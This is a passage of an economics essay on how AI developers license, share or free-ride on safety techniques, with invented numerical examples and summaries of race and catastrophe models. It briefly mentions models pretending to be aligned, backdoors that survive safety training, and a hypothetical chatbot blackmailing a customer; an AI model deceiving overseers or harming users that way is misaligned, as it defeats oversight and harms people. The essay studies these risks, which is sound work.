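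Suppose research costs 200 and succeeds half the time, and the methods each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, *r* is 0.1 and the research is worthwhile when the damage from an accident, *D*, is more than about 4,400. If *r* is 0.9, *D* would have to exceed 40,000. If the methods always fail together, the research is a waste however bad the accident would be. Firms will use a lower figure for *D* than society would, so they may dismiss research as duplication when its benefit to society would exceed its cost.

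Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and ask which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The list includes RLHF and two cheap alternatives. One replaces human feedback with feedback from an AI model. The other, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Six of the conditions could make both alternatives fail, and five of those six could also make RLHF fail. For instance, all three could fail if a model learned early on to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer were as hard as producing it. If the leader used one of these methods, a laggard that developed another would therefore add little protection against failure.

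Other pairs of methods overlap much less in their weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations of concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, these two methods share only one weakness, that a model may apply what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways. If the leader used representation engineering, the laggard's work on debate could be well worth keeping, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

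Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. It rests on theoretical arguments about a small selection of techniques, and the table does not estimate how often any two would fail together. They cite some experimental support for the general concern from Hubinger and colleagues, who found that RLHF, adversarial training and training on examples of good behaviour together could not reliably remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

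Commercial pressure may also reduce the variety of techniques that competition would otherwise produce. The three techniques with the most similar weaknesses are also easy to add to standard language model training. The two that share the fewest weaknesses with those three have a high safety tax. A laggard short of money would probably choose a cheap method, so an early licence may often prevent research that would have produced a technique with nearly the same flaws as the leader's. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed to pursue the expensive alternatives.

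Variety in safety methods among firms also differs from several layers of protection on one system. Suppose two firms each run one system, and each method fails 10% of the time. Suppose also that different methods fail independently, while a shared method fails at both firms at once.

| What the firms use | At least one system fails | Both systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's method at both firms | 10% | 10% |
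| A different method at each firm | 19% | 1% |
| Both methods at both firms | 1% | 1% |

If a single failure anywhere could cause a catastrophe, it is better for both firms to rely on the leader's method than for each to rely on its own. If the main danger is that every system fails at once, leaving nothing safe to switch to, it is much better for the firms to use different methods. In either case, it is best for both firms to run both methods, but that requires the laggard to do its research and the firms to share the results afterwards. An early licence that ends the laggard's research rules this out.

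The firms could keep some of this insurance by writing it into the deal. If the fee were 333 instead of 467, the laggard could agree to spend part of its saving on a method with different weaknesses. Neither firm would have much reason to want this clause unless it expected to bear a large share of the damage from an accident, so a regulator or public funder might have to require the extra work or pay for it.

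### What a licence tells a rival

A licence can also encourage a competitor's research by showing that a technique is possible. Kayı and Roig (2026), in *Strategic Licensing with Retail Competition*, model two innovators working on the same cost-saving technology without knowing whether it is feasible. Each can license its invention only to its own retailer, and the two retailers compete. An innovator cannot see its rival's research or results, but it can see when the rival grants a licence, and so learns that the technology works.

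Innovators also learn from the absence of a licence. Suppose two innovators start out believing that the project has a 50% chance of being feasible, and that a feasible project would take each of them a year on average. If each expects the other to license a discovery at once, a year without a licence means that both have failed so far, and their estimate of that chance falls to 12%. If a successful rival might be keeping quiet, an innovator learns only from its own failure, and its estimate falls to 27%. In both cases, an innovator eventually gives up if it neither makes the discovery nor is offered a licence.

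An innovator that succeeds may therefore delay licensing until its rival quits. Whether it does so depends on the retailers' products:

- If the products are strong complements, so that an improvement in one increases demand for the other, the innovator licenses immediately because it wants its rival to succeed.
- If they are moderately close substitutes, it licenses an early discovery at once, since waiting would cost too much in lost fees. It holds back a later discovery because the rival is already close to giving up.
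- If they are very close substitutes, it waits for the rival to quit however early the discovery comes.

Kayı and Roig conclude that competition authorities should watch for withheld licences where products are substitutes and innovations are incremental.

AI developers sell fairly close substitutes, which suggests they will delay. The innovators in the model earn nothing until they license, but an AI developer can use a safety technique in its own products while it waits, so it has less to lose by waiting. But using the technique may reveal that it works, because customers and researchers can test whether a model resists jailbreaks, and a developer that wants credit for safety will often announce its results.

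A laggard that licenses the leader's technique has less reason to do its own research, but one that learns only that the problem can be solved has more. A developer that announced a result but kept the method private could therefore encourage competitors to look for their own methods. Society could benefit if those methods had different weaknesses, but until competitors found them, their systems would lack a protection that already existed.

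## Free-riding on a rival's safety research

A developer that tries to keep a safety method private may not succeed for long, and it earns no fee when the method spreads to competitors in the ways described here. Researchers publish papers, employees move to competitors, and engineers who know that a method works can often rebuild it from a few hints. Former OpenAI employees, for instance, founded Anthropic and took their knowledge of training language models with them.

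A firm that expects to get safety research for free has less reason to fund its own. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies and countries may spend too little on safety because they can benefit from what others spend.

### Who pays for the technique

The author invented the following example and its numbers. A technique costs 100 to develop and is worth 120 to each firm, whichever firm develops it. The 120 accounts for any sales lost to a rival that also uses the technique. The firms decide simultaneously whether to develop it, without seeing each other's plans.

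With two firms, the technique would bring them 240 for an outlay of 100. One firm's profit depends on what both do:

| | Rival develops it | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm develops it | 20 | 20 |
| Firm waits | 120 | 0 |

Each firm would develop the technique if it were sure that the other would not, since a gain of 20 is better than nothing. But each would much prefer the other to develop it. The game has two stable outcomes in which one firm develops the technique and the other waits, and the example does not determine which firm does which.

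If the firms are alike and cannot agree on roles, economists usually look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every firm develops the technique with the same probability, *p*, and none could do better by changing its own odds. A firm that develops the technique earns 20 for certain. A firm that waits earns 120 if at least one of the others develops it. A firm will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same on average. With *n* firms, this means

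$$120-100=120\left[1-(1-p)^{n-1}\right]$$

It follows that $(1-p)^{n-1}=5/6$, and the chance that nobody develops the technique is

$$(1-p)^n=\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

With two firms, each develops the technique one time in six, and nobody does so about 69% of the time. With four firms, the technique's total value doubles, but each firm develops it only about 6% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 78%. That chance approaches 83% as more firms join.

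Free-riding hurts the firms themselves, apart from any harm to bystanders. *Safety and performance with competing managers* models the same problem, assuming that everyone benefits equally when anyone invests in safety. The managers end up less safe than they would all like to be.

Differences between firms can solve the problem. If the technique costs 100 to develop and is worth 120 to the leader but only 80 to the laggard, the leader will develop it, knowing that the laggard never will. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but a developer that has most of the customers, and therefore bears most of the accident costs, could be in the same position. If the technique is worth 80 to each of two firms, however, neither will develop it alone, even though it is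 worth 160 to them together.

### When joint research increases spending

Many techniques leak only in part. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, study how the amount of leakage affects research. Two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers in the Cournot market described earlier. Firm *i*'s unit cost is

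$$c_i=A-x_i-s\,x_j$$

Here *A* is the cost before any research, $x_i$ is the saving from the firm's own research, and $x_j$ is the rival's saving from its own research. The spillover parameter, *s*, is the share of the rival's saving that the firm gets for free, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each further saving costs more than the one before.

If the price is 100 minus total output, firm *i* sells

$$q_i=\frac{100-A+(2-s)\,x_i+(2s-1)\,x_j}{3}$$

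The last term shows how a rival's research affects the firm's sales. The part that leaks lowers the firm's cost, which raises its sales by 2*s*/3 per unit of the rival's research. The same research makes the rival more competitive, which lowers the firm's sales by 1/3 per unit. These effects cancel out when *s* is one half.

In the model, firms that cooperate on research set their research spending to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers. A firm deciding alone ignores how its research affects its rival. If more than half of the research leaks, the rival benefits, so deciding jointly raises spending. If less than half leaks, the rival is harmed, so deciding jointly lowers spending.

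The model's formulas give the following amounts of research per firm if both start with a cost of 40 and a saving of *x* costs 2.5*x*²:

| Share that leaks (*s*) | Firms decide separately | Firms decide jointly | Best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 16.0 |

Joint research does the most good when leakage is high, but it still falls well short of the ideal. That ideal also assumes that the firms produce as much as customers could usefully buy. The true shortfall in safety research would be larger because the model leaves out harm to bystanders.

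If the firms also set their output together, they would do even more research, because they could keep more of the gains. With *s* at 0.8, research would rise from 5.6 to 6.4. But the price would rise from 53 to 64, so customers would be worse off.

In an erratum to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) correct the ranking for low spillovers. When *s* is 0.4 or less, separate research comes closer to the ideal than joint research does. They also say that spillovers are larger for general research, which firms find harder to keep to themselves than work on a specific application, and for standardised products, which make a rival's results easier to use. By these standards, rivals probably benefit a great deal from a general training method such as RLHF, and less from a filter that a developer has tuned to its own product.

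Cooperation can also change the amount of leakage. The erratum gives the example of integrated laboratories, where partners might share everything they learn, raising *s* to 1. In the numerical example, two firms that work separately with *s* at 0.2 each cut their costs by 6.4. A joint laboratory that raised *s* to 1 would cut each firm's costs by 13. Low spillovers are therefore only a weak reason to avoid a laboratory that shares everything, though they are a reason to avoid joint budgets that leave each firm's results private.

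The calculation adds the firms' savings together, but two teams that found the same method would save less than that sum. The benefit of a joint laboratory would therefore depend on how well the partners divided the work.

### Learning enough to copy

Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argue in *Innovation and Learning* that a firm needs research of its own to recognise, understand and apply what others have found, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that leaked knowledge is ready to use. Research therefore produces both new results and the ability to use other people's. This gives a firm a reason to keep spending on research even when a lot of knowledge leaks, and more leakage can sometimes lead it to spend more.

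A developer that cut its safety team because it could read everyone else's papers might soon be unable to use them. A paper about a training method may leave out some failed experiments or data choices, and a team that has trained similar models will find it easier to fill the gaps.

Suppose the technique in the example still costs 100 to develop, but a firm that waits must spend 60 on its own engineers to make its rival's technique work. Copying is then worth 60 instead of 120. With two firms, each develops the technique one time in three, and the chance that neither does falls from 69% to 44%. If copying costs 100 or more, waiting has no advantage, and both firms develop the technique themselves.

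The firms gain nothing on average when copying becomes harder. Each still expects to earn 20, because the extra chance of having the technique only makes up for what it spends on copying and duplicate research. The benefit goes to outsiders whom the technique protects.

*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* lets two firms do joint research and their own research at the same time, whereas most models treat joint research as a replacement for a firm's own. It finds that each kind of research reinforces the other. Joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share rises with spillovers. A joint safety laboratory would therefore not necessarily lead its members to close their own safety teams.

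### Lessons from cybersecurity

Companies that share information about cyberattacks face a similar choice. The US government encouraged industries to set up centres where members report attacks and exchange defences, and 19 technology companies announced one in January 2001. Two of the best-known economic models of such arrangements differ on whether sharing makes firms spend less on security.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each protect a set of information, such as customer records, and lose a fixed amount if someone breaks in. When the firms share security information, part of each one's security spending also protects the other. In the model, each firm then spends less, and its security can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily the other firm's spending can replace its own. Both firms gain in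 every case because sharing makes any given level of security cheaper.

A hypothetical example shows why such an agreement is hard to keep. Suppose each firm wants 120 worth of protection, and half of what a firm spends also protects the other if it shares its research. If both share, each can spend 80 and get the remaining 40 from its partner. If one firm stops sharing, its partner must spend 120. Half of that still protects the first firm, which now needs to spend only 60. Each firm can therefore save 20 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps sharing, but if both break it, each must spend 120.

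Gordon and colleagues likewise conclude that firms will renege unless they have a reason to keep sharing. Their model also assumes that a firm never gains from a break-in at its rival, and they acknowledge that such a gain would by itself discourage sharing. Customers can easily switch between AI services, so the assumption is probably too optimistic for failures that they notice.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, find that sharing can make firms spend more on security. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Investment and sharing both attract customers to the industry, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that they are "strategic complements", which means that when one firm does more of either, the other gains by doing more too.

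The two papers reach different conclusions because they count different benefits. Gordon and colleagues count the losses that security prevents. Once a partner's knowledge has prevented some of those losses, a firm's own spending has fewer left to prevent. Gal-Or and Ghose concentrate on sales, and a firm that can win more customers through security has a reason to keep investing. They also allow for savings on security costs, and find that firms have less incentive to share and invest if those costs depend on how much the firms sell.

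Whether sharing safety research leads AI developers to invest less in it probably depends on the type of risk, since customers mainly reward work on failures they can see. Sharing better filters against jailbreaks could increase demand and keep developers investing. Sharing work on rare catastrophes is more likely to reduce spending, as Gordon and colleagues predict.

Gal-Or and Ghose also find that sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are more alike. In their model, sharing weakens price competition, which benefits firms selling similar products most, partly at their customers' expense. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that sharing training data is less valuable when products are more alike, because better data make a rival compete harder.

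Sharing through a central body also carries risks. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how the software firm NGSS accused CERT, a government-supported reporting centre, of passing NGSS's reports of security flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. NGSS eventually cut ties with the centre. A shared database of jailbreaks could cause similar disputes among AI developers, and a leak from it would also help attackers.

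### Waiting for a rival to launch

A developer can also learn from what happens when a rival releases a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI system and can launch it now or later. A firm that waits can test its system privately and watch what happens to its rival's. The two systems may share flaws because developers use similar methods, so a safe launch by the rival makes the waiting firm more confident that its own system is safe, and an accident makes it less confident. But the firm that launches first keeps a larger share of the market.

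This example applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers. If the systems are safe, the market yields a total of 100 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that both systems are unsafe. If they are, launching causes an accident that costs the firms in the market a total of 500. Private tests detect the danger 85% of the time. A firm that launches first keeps 55% of the market if its rival follows.

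| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches now | 30 | 24 |
| Firm waits | 36 | 26 |

A firm earns more by waiting whatever its rival does, so neither launches. Each earns 26 instead of the 30 it would have earned if both had launched. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry". In their model, it can occur when the systems have similar risks and private tests are not very reliable.

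Firms can instead rush to launch when testing is better and being first matters more. If tests detect the danger 95% of the time and the first firm keeps 80% of the market, both firms launch immediately and earn 30 each, although they would have earned 35 each if both had waited. Greater similarity between the systems can make this race to the bottom more likely.

Entry is "insufficient" here only when judged by the firms' joint profit. Suppose customers also gain 100 in each period that a safe product is available, and an accident does 1,500 of total damage. In the first example, society then gains 20 if both firms launch now and 77 if both wait. Choi and colleagues find that early launches are bad for society whenever the possible damage is large enough, unless the future matters much more than the present. Free-riding that delays launches can therefore protect the public, unlike free-riding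 on research, which leaves the public with fewer safety techniques.

The model does not include spending on safety research, but it suggests that firms would benefit from sharing test results. Choi and colleagues assume that each firm keeps its results private. If the firms in the first example shared them, and their tests failed independently, both tests would miss the danger only about 2% of the time. Each firm would then earn 39 by waiting, more than it could earn any other way.

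The firms would need to agree to share their results before testing, when each would gladly promise its own in return for the other's. A firm that has already found a danger will not launch in any case, so it gains nothing from warning its rival unless it expects the rival's accident to hurt it too.

### Paying for research that others can use

A government can pay for research that firms would rather leave to each other. In the example with two firms, a grant of 50 to any firm that develops the technique lowers the chance that nobody does so from 69% to 17%. However, both firms now develop it 34% of the time, and in those cases the government pays two grants.

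The government would do better to choose one firm. A firm that expects its rival to wait already gains 20 by going ahead, so even a small grant might be enough if it showed which firm would do the work. In practice, the government would not know what the technique was worth to each firm, and the firms would have good reason to overstate how much they needed.

Public money can also replace private spending, much as a model provider's safety training can replace its customers' training in Tsoy's model. Public money adds more when it pays for work no firm would do alone, such as a technique worth 80 to each of two firms, or the expensive alignment methods Dung and Mai would leave to public projects.

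Blomquist and colleagues see the public-good argument as a reason for more public investment, but they warn that some safety research makes AI systems more capable. A grant for such research could therefore speed up development of the systems it was supposed to make safer. Governments can also free-ride on each other, although a country with enough at stake might pay for the research anyway.

Developers could instead pool their money. If two firms each pay 50 for the technique, each gains 70, and if four firms each pay 25, each gains 95. If one of the four refuses, the other three can still pay 33 each and gain 87. The firm that refused gains 120, so every firm would prefer to be the one that refuses.

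The firms could agree that the project will go ahead only if all four pay. A firm that refuses would then expect to gain just 20, the average when each decides at random. This works only if that firm believes the other three would give up a project that would still benefit them. The firms could also withhold the technique from any firm that does not pay, but that firm's system would then be less safe. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter developers from forming a pool even when they all want one.

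An insurer that covers every developer has a stronger reason to pay for safety research because it saves money wherever the technique prevents an accident. If the 120 in the example consists entirely of accident costs, and one insurer covers four developers in full, the technique costs the insurer 100 and saves it 480. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover the major AI developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. If several insurers competed, each would worry that its research was helping its competitors' customers, and the insurers would free-ride on one another.

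Insurers have paid for safety research in other industries, but critics cite cases in which insurers failed to coordinate or undercharged risky customers to gain market share. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. He thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form unless governments require developers to buy the insurance. That would be a considerable change, since most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

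Insurance also makes developers less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer pays 90% of accident costs, the technique saves a developer 12 instead of 120. No developer would pay 100 to develop it, and one that found it inconvenient might not use it. The insurer would have to fund the research, check that its customers applied the results, and charge more to those that did not.

An insurer also would not pay to prevent damage that it does not cover. If its policies cap payouts, it has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap, and the worst disasters would exceed it. If only one country requires the insurance, developers elsewhere could use the published research without paying premiums.

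## When a safer rival benefits the developer that shares

A developer may want to share its safety technique with a competitor for free if a disaster at the competitor could ruin the developer. A smaller accident at the competitor could also hurt the developer by making customers distrust AI in general or leading governments to regulate the whole industry.

Developers have a clearer reason to share techniques that prevent disasters than techniques that prevent ordinary accidents. No developer gains from a disaster, but an ordinary accident at a rival can help a developer's business.

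### Disasters, lost trust and new rules

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that advance their AI capabilities while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the leader's capabilities exceed the level of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If that risk is high enough, a leader that cares only about profit will pause until safety or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, both firms may race forever. The firms cannot speed up safety knowledge, so the model does not cover sharing, but it shows that a common danger can change how selfish firms behave.

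The effect of lost trust is less clear, because an accident at one company can also send its customers to another. In the two-firm example, the leader's unit cost is 20, the laggard's is 40, and the leader earns 1,111. If an accident drove the laggard out of business and every customer still wanted AI services, the leader would have the market to itself and earn 1,600. The leader would be worse off only if more than 31% of customers stopped buying AI services.

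Customers are more likely to give up on AI if they think all the systems have the same flaws. Choi and colleagues point out that developers now adapt most language systems from a few foundation models (large general-purpose models), so nearly all of them may in fact inherit the same biases.

New regulation would hurt the leader too, but often not enough to justify sharing a valuable technique. Suppose an accident led to a rule that cost every developer 10 per unit. The leader's profit would fall from 1,111 to 900, and the laggard's from 178 to 100. If sharing cut the chance of such an accident from 20% to 12%, it would save the leader about 17 on average. But sharing a technique that lowered the laggard's cost to 20 per unit would reduce the leader's profit by 400.

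Some developers might welcome the rule. University of Chicago professor Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says in an article from the university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms may support regulation because they face less pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals when all are under the same constraints.

### Failures that customers cannot compare

People often argue that developers have more reason to share safety work than capability work, because safety failures are harder to attribute to one company and harder to recover from.

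If ChatGPT cannot solve a customer's problem and Claude can, Anthropic can demonstrate the difference and win the sale. If ChatGPT blackmailed a customer, the customer might stop using AI instead of switching to Claude. Anthropic would struggle to show that Claude was any safer, because such failures are rare. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses would need about 30,000 uses without a failure.

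Recovery also differs. If ChatGPT can't answer a question, the user can ask Claude a minute later. But a large enough disaster may leave every developer without customers.

The same argument implies that developers will do too little safety research, for the free-riding reasons given earlier. A developer that already had a technique would gladly share it as long as it lost no sales by doing so, but willingness to share does not fund the development of new techniques.

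One objection is that much safety work improves the product. A model that refuses harmless requests frustrates customers as much as one that cannot carry them out, and a competitor can easily show them that its own model does not refuse. Teaching a model which requests to refuse therefore helps sell it, and a developer has no more reason to share that technique than any other feature. The same is true of much of what RLHF achieves.

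Besides refusals, safety work includes tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring for deception and protection against the theft of model weights, none of which give customers better answers. The argument for sharing is strongest for these techniques and weak for those that users notice every day.

Demand for AI safety and security also varies between business, consumer and government markets because the customers have different incentives, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A hospital that would have to answer for an AI system's mistakes probably cares more about safety than someone asking for recipes. Sharing the same technique could therefore deprive one developer of a selling point but barely hurt another with different customers.

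### When a free gift pays

A developer that gives a technique away accepts a lower profit in return for a lower risk of disaster. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a disaster if it does not share and $p_1$ the chance if it does. If no disaster happens, its profit is $\pi_0$ without sharing and $\pi_1$ with sharing. If a disaster happens, it earns nothing and has other losses, $X$, such as the profits it would have made in later years.

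Without sharing, the developer can expect

$$(1-p_0)\,\pi_0-p_0X$$

and with sharing it can expect

$$(1-p_1)\,\pi_1-p_1X$$

The gift pays if the second amount is larger, which is the same as

$$(p_0-p_1)(\pi_1+X)>(1-p_0)(\pi_0-\pi_1)$$

The left side is the reduction in the risk of disaster multiplied by everything the developer would lose if a disaster happened after sharing. The right side is the profit it gives up by sharing multiplied by the chance that no disaster would have happened even without sharing.

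In the two-firm example, sharing reduces the leader's profit from 1,111 to 711. If it also cuts the risk from 5% to 3%, the leader's other losses in a disaster must exceed about 18,300 to justify a free gift. The threshold changes with the size of the risk and with the rival's starting position:

| Laggard's cost before the gift | Profit given up | Risk of disaster | Other losses must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
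| 40 | 400 | from 5% to 3% | 18,300 |
| 40 | 400 | from 5% to 1% | 8,800 |
| 40 | 400 | from 50% to 30% | 290 |
| 55 | 758 | from 5% to 3% | 35,300 |

A fee from the laggard would lower all these thresholds. If the technique costs the leader no profit, the right side of the condition is zero, and any fall in the risk is enough to make sharing worthwhile.

A loss of 18,300 is more than 16 times what the leader earns in the example, but future profits can add up to that much. Suppose the example covers one year, a disaster could happen only in that year, and the laggard would catch up the year after with or without the gift. The leader would expect to earn 711 in every later year. If it discounts future profits at 3% a year, they are worth about 23,700 today, more than 18,300, so the gift benefits the leader. At 5% they are worth about 14,200, which is too little for the gift to benefit it.

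If the laggard would never catch up without the gift, however, the leader would give up 36% of its profit every year. Profits alone could justify that only if the risk of disaster was above 36%. Giving the technique away therefore makes most sense when competitors will soon have an equally good one but need the protection now.

Society would benefit from sharing in every row of the table. Even if the risk stayed the same, sharing with the laggard whose cost is 40 would raise the firms' combined profit by 133 and customers' surplus by 333. Society also has more to lose in a disaster than the developer. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm is liable for only part of the harm its system causes, and a developer would rarely be liable at all for harm caused by a competitor's system.

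The condition also assumes that the developer cares only about its own profits and losses. Some developers may fear a rival's victory for other reasons, such as distrust of what the rival would do with a very powerful system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes such feelings with a measure called enmity, taken from a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. At an enmity of 0, a firm does not mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

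If winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a firm with enmity *e* and a chance *w* of winning the race can expect

$$(1-p)\left[w+(1-w)(1-e)\right]$$

where *p* is the risk of disaster. Suppose sharing cuts that risk from 5% to 3% but also reduces the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 55%. The gift pays only if the leader's enmity is below about 0.35.

The risk people will accept to beat a rival can change as a project goes on. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) recalls that scientists building the American atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project feared an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. He later decided that the work could continue if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million.

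### Whether publishing alignment methods is free

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, claims that publishing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically". The essay is mainly about governments. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers from AI systems. If it keeps the method secret, its adversaries keep using worse ones, and the risk that one of them loses control of its AI stays the same. If it publishes the method, its adversaries become safer, and the United States keeps its lead because the method does not help anyone train a bigger model.

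If a government or company would give up nothing by publishing something that reduces a risk it shares with others, it should publish it.

The premise is true only of some methods. The essay concedes that RLHF improves capability as well as safety, and that alignment methods vary in how much they improve capability. Monitoring systems, test results and tools for examining a model's internals would give a competitor little extra capability. For methods that improve both, the essay suggests leaving out the details that improve capability, and accepting a small disadvantage where that is impossible. But leaving out details would make a method harder to reproduce, so competitors might get less protection from it.

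Even a small loss of profit can outweigh the benefit of sharing. If sharing cuts the risk of disaster from 5% to 3% and there are no other losses to fear, the developer benefits only if sharing lowers its profit by less than about 2%. In the two-firm example, the leader would gain from sharing a technique that reduced the laggard's cost from 40 to 39, but lose from sharing one that reduced it to 38. Sharing a filter that saved a competitor 18% of its computing cost, as in the earlier comparison of Anthropic's two versions, would probably cost the developer more than it gained unless a disaster also threatened its future profits.

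Critics reply that alignment methods are valuable intellectual property, and that companies will not readily share them with competitors. Customers would pay a lot for an AI agent that they could trust with their bank accounts without supervision. A developer that could prove its systems were safe would have a strong selling point if its rivals could not do the same.

Customers might not recognise such a proof. The technical argument might be so complicated that only a few hundred people, or nobody, could check it. Customers might also choose a very capable model that sometimes lies over a weaker but more honest one. But most people cannot check the safety of a medicine either, so they rely on a regulator that can. If a government institute or another trusted body certified AI systems, customers could compare them more easily. Developers would then have more reason to invest in safety and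 less reason to give their methods away.

The claim that publishing puts the publisher at no disadvantage is therefore more convincing for governments than for companies. A method with no military use may still help a company sell its product. The claim is still roughly right for companies when it concerns security practices and many evaluations.

### How much danger one developer creates for the others

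The benefit of a free gift also depends on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose two laggards each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a technique would cut that to 3% for any firm that used it. If their systems would fail for unrelated reasons, helping either laggard reduces the total risk. If a single flaw in their common methods would make both fail together, the total risk is only as low as that of the less safe firm:

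| Who receives the technique | Unrelated failures | One common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Neither laggard | 9.8% | 5% |
| One laggard | 7.9% | 5% |
| Both laggards | 5.9% | 3% |

When rivals share the same flaw, giving a technique privately to one laggard achieves nothing, so the leader should either publish it or keep it. Polborn's model has this structure. Several firms choose how tightly to restrict the same risky technology, and a catastrophe happens if any of them loosens its restrictions past a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Looser restrictions make a firm more likely to win. In equilibrium, every firm loosens its restrictions to the same level, and only the preferences of the most reckless firm determine whether a given level can last. A careful firm gains nothing by staying stricter than the rest, because the danger is the same and its chance of winning is lower.

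*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes instead that the developers' hazards add up. In its main scenario, three developers race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and takes into account only a third of the hazard it creates for the industry.

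*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer and maximises their joint payoff:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the difference comes from the combination of developers wanting to win a commercial prize and ignoring the harm they cause each other. If each developer still competed for the prize but counted all the hazard from its own research, it would use 3.1% of its computing power for that research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but developers still ignored the harm to each other, the chance would be 12%.

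These assumptions give a rough estimate of what a safer rival is worth. Each of the three racing developers contributes a third of the total hazard. If one became perfectly safe and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 60%. Under the free-gift condition, another developer that cared only about its profits would give up as much as 37% of them to make that rival perfectly safe. No real technique would do that, so 37% is an upper limit.

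The largest share of profit a developer would give up falls quickly at lower levels of risk. It is 9% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the paper's lower case, and about 3.5% if it starts at 10%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper does not present it as an estimate of the real danger. The paper also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these surveys do not assume the very fast race in the scenario.

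The paper holds each developer's safety effort fixed, so it does not model the sharing of safety techniques. It does consider the publication of capability research. If every developer immediately published all its findings, none could get ahead by working faster, and each would bear the danger and enjoy the benefits of its research in the same proportion. The developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This result depends on complete and immediate publication. A delay would give the publisher a head start, and foreign competitors could use the findings too.

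In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When more firms divide the same total resources, each devotes a smaller share of its own to safety, and the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe rises.

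Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region".

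In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms choose between speed and safety, so any lesson about sharing techniques is an inference. But leaving the race is pointless for a firm because it would still be exposed to a disaster at a rival. The same reasoning seems to strengthen the case for sharing, since making the rival safer protects the firm from that disaster.

Polborn's earlier model leads to the opposite conclusion, that two competitors are the most dangerous case and adding more makes each of them more careful. With many rivals, a firm that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions is about 23% weaker with four firms than with two. The results probably differ in part because restrictions in the earlier model use up no resources, while safety in the later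 one takes money and computing power away from speed. The later model's assumption seems closer to how AI companies work.

A leader that wanted to reduce the danger would probably do best to help the firms that are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is weak evidence about how companies behave, but the result fits the incentives, since unsafe development could help players catch up.

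But sharing safety techniques with a firm that is far behind also costs the leader the most profit, and a firm desperate to catch up might use the extra safety to move faster.

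## Why a safety technique is hard to price

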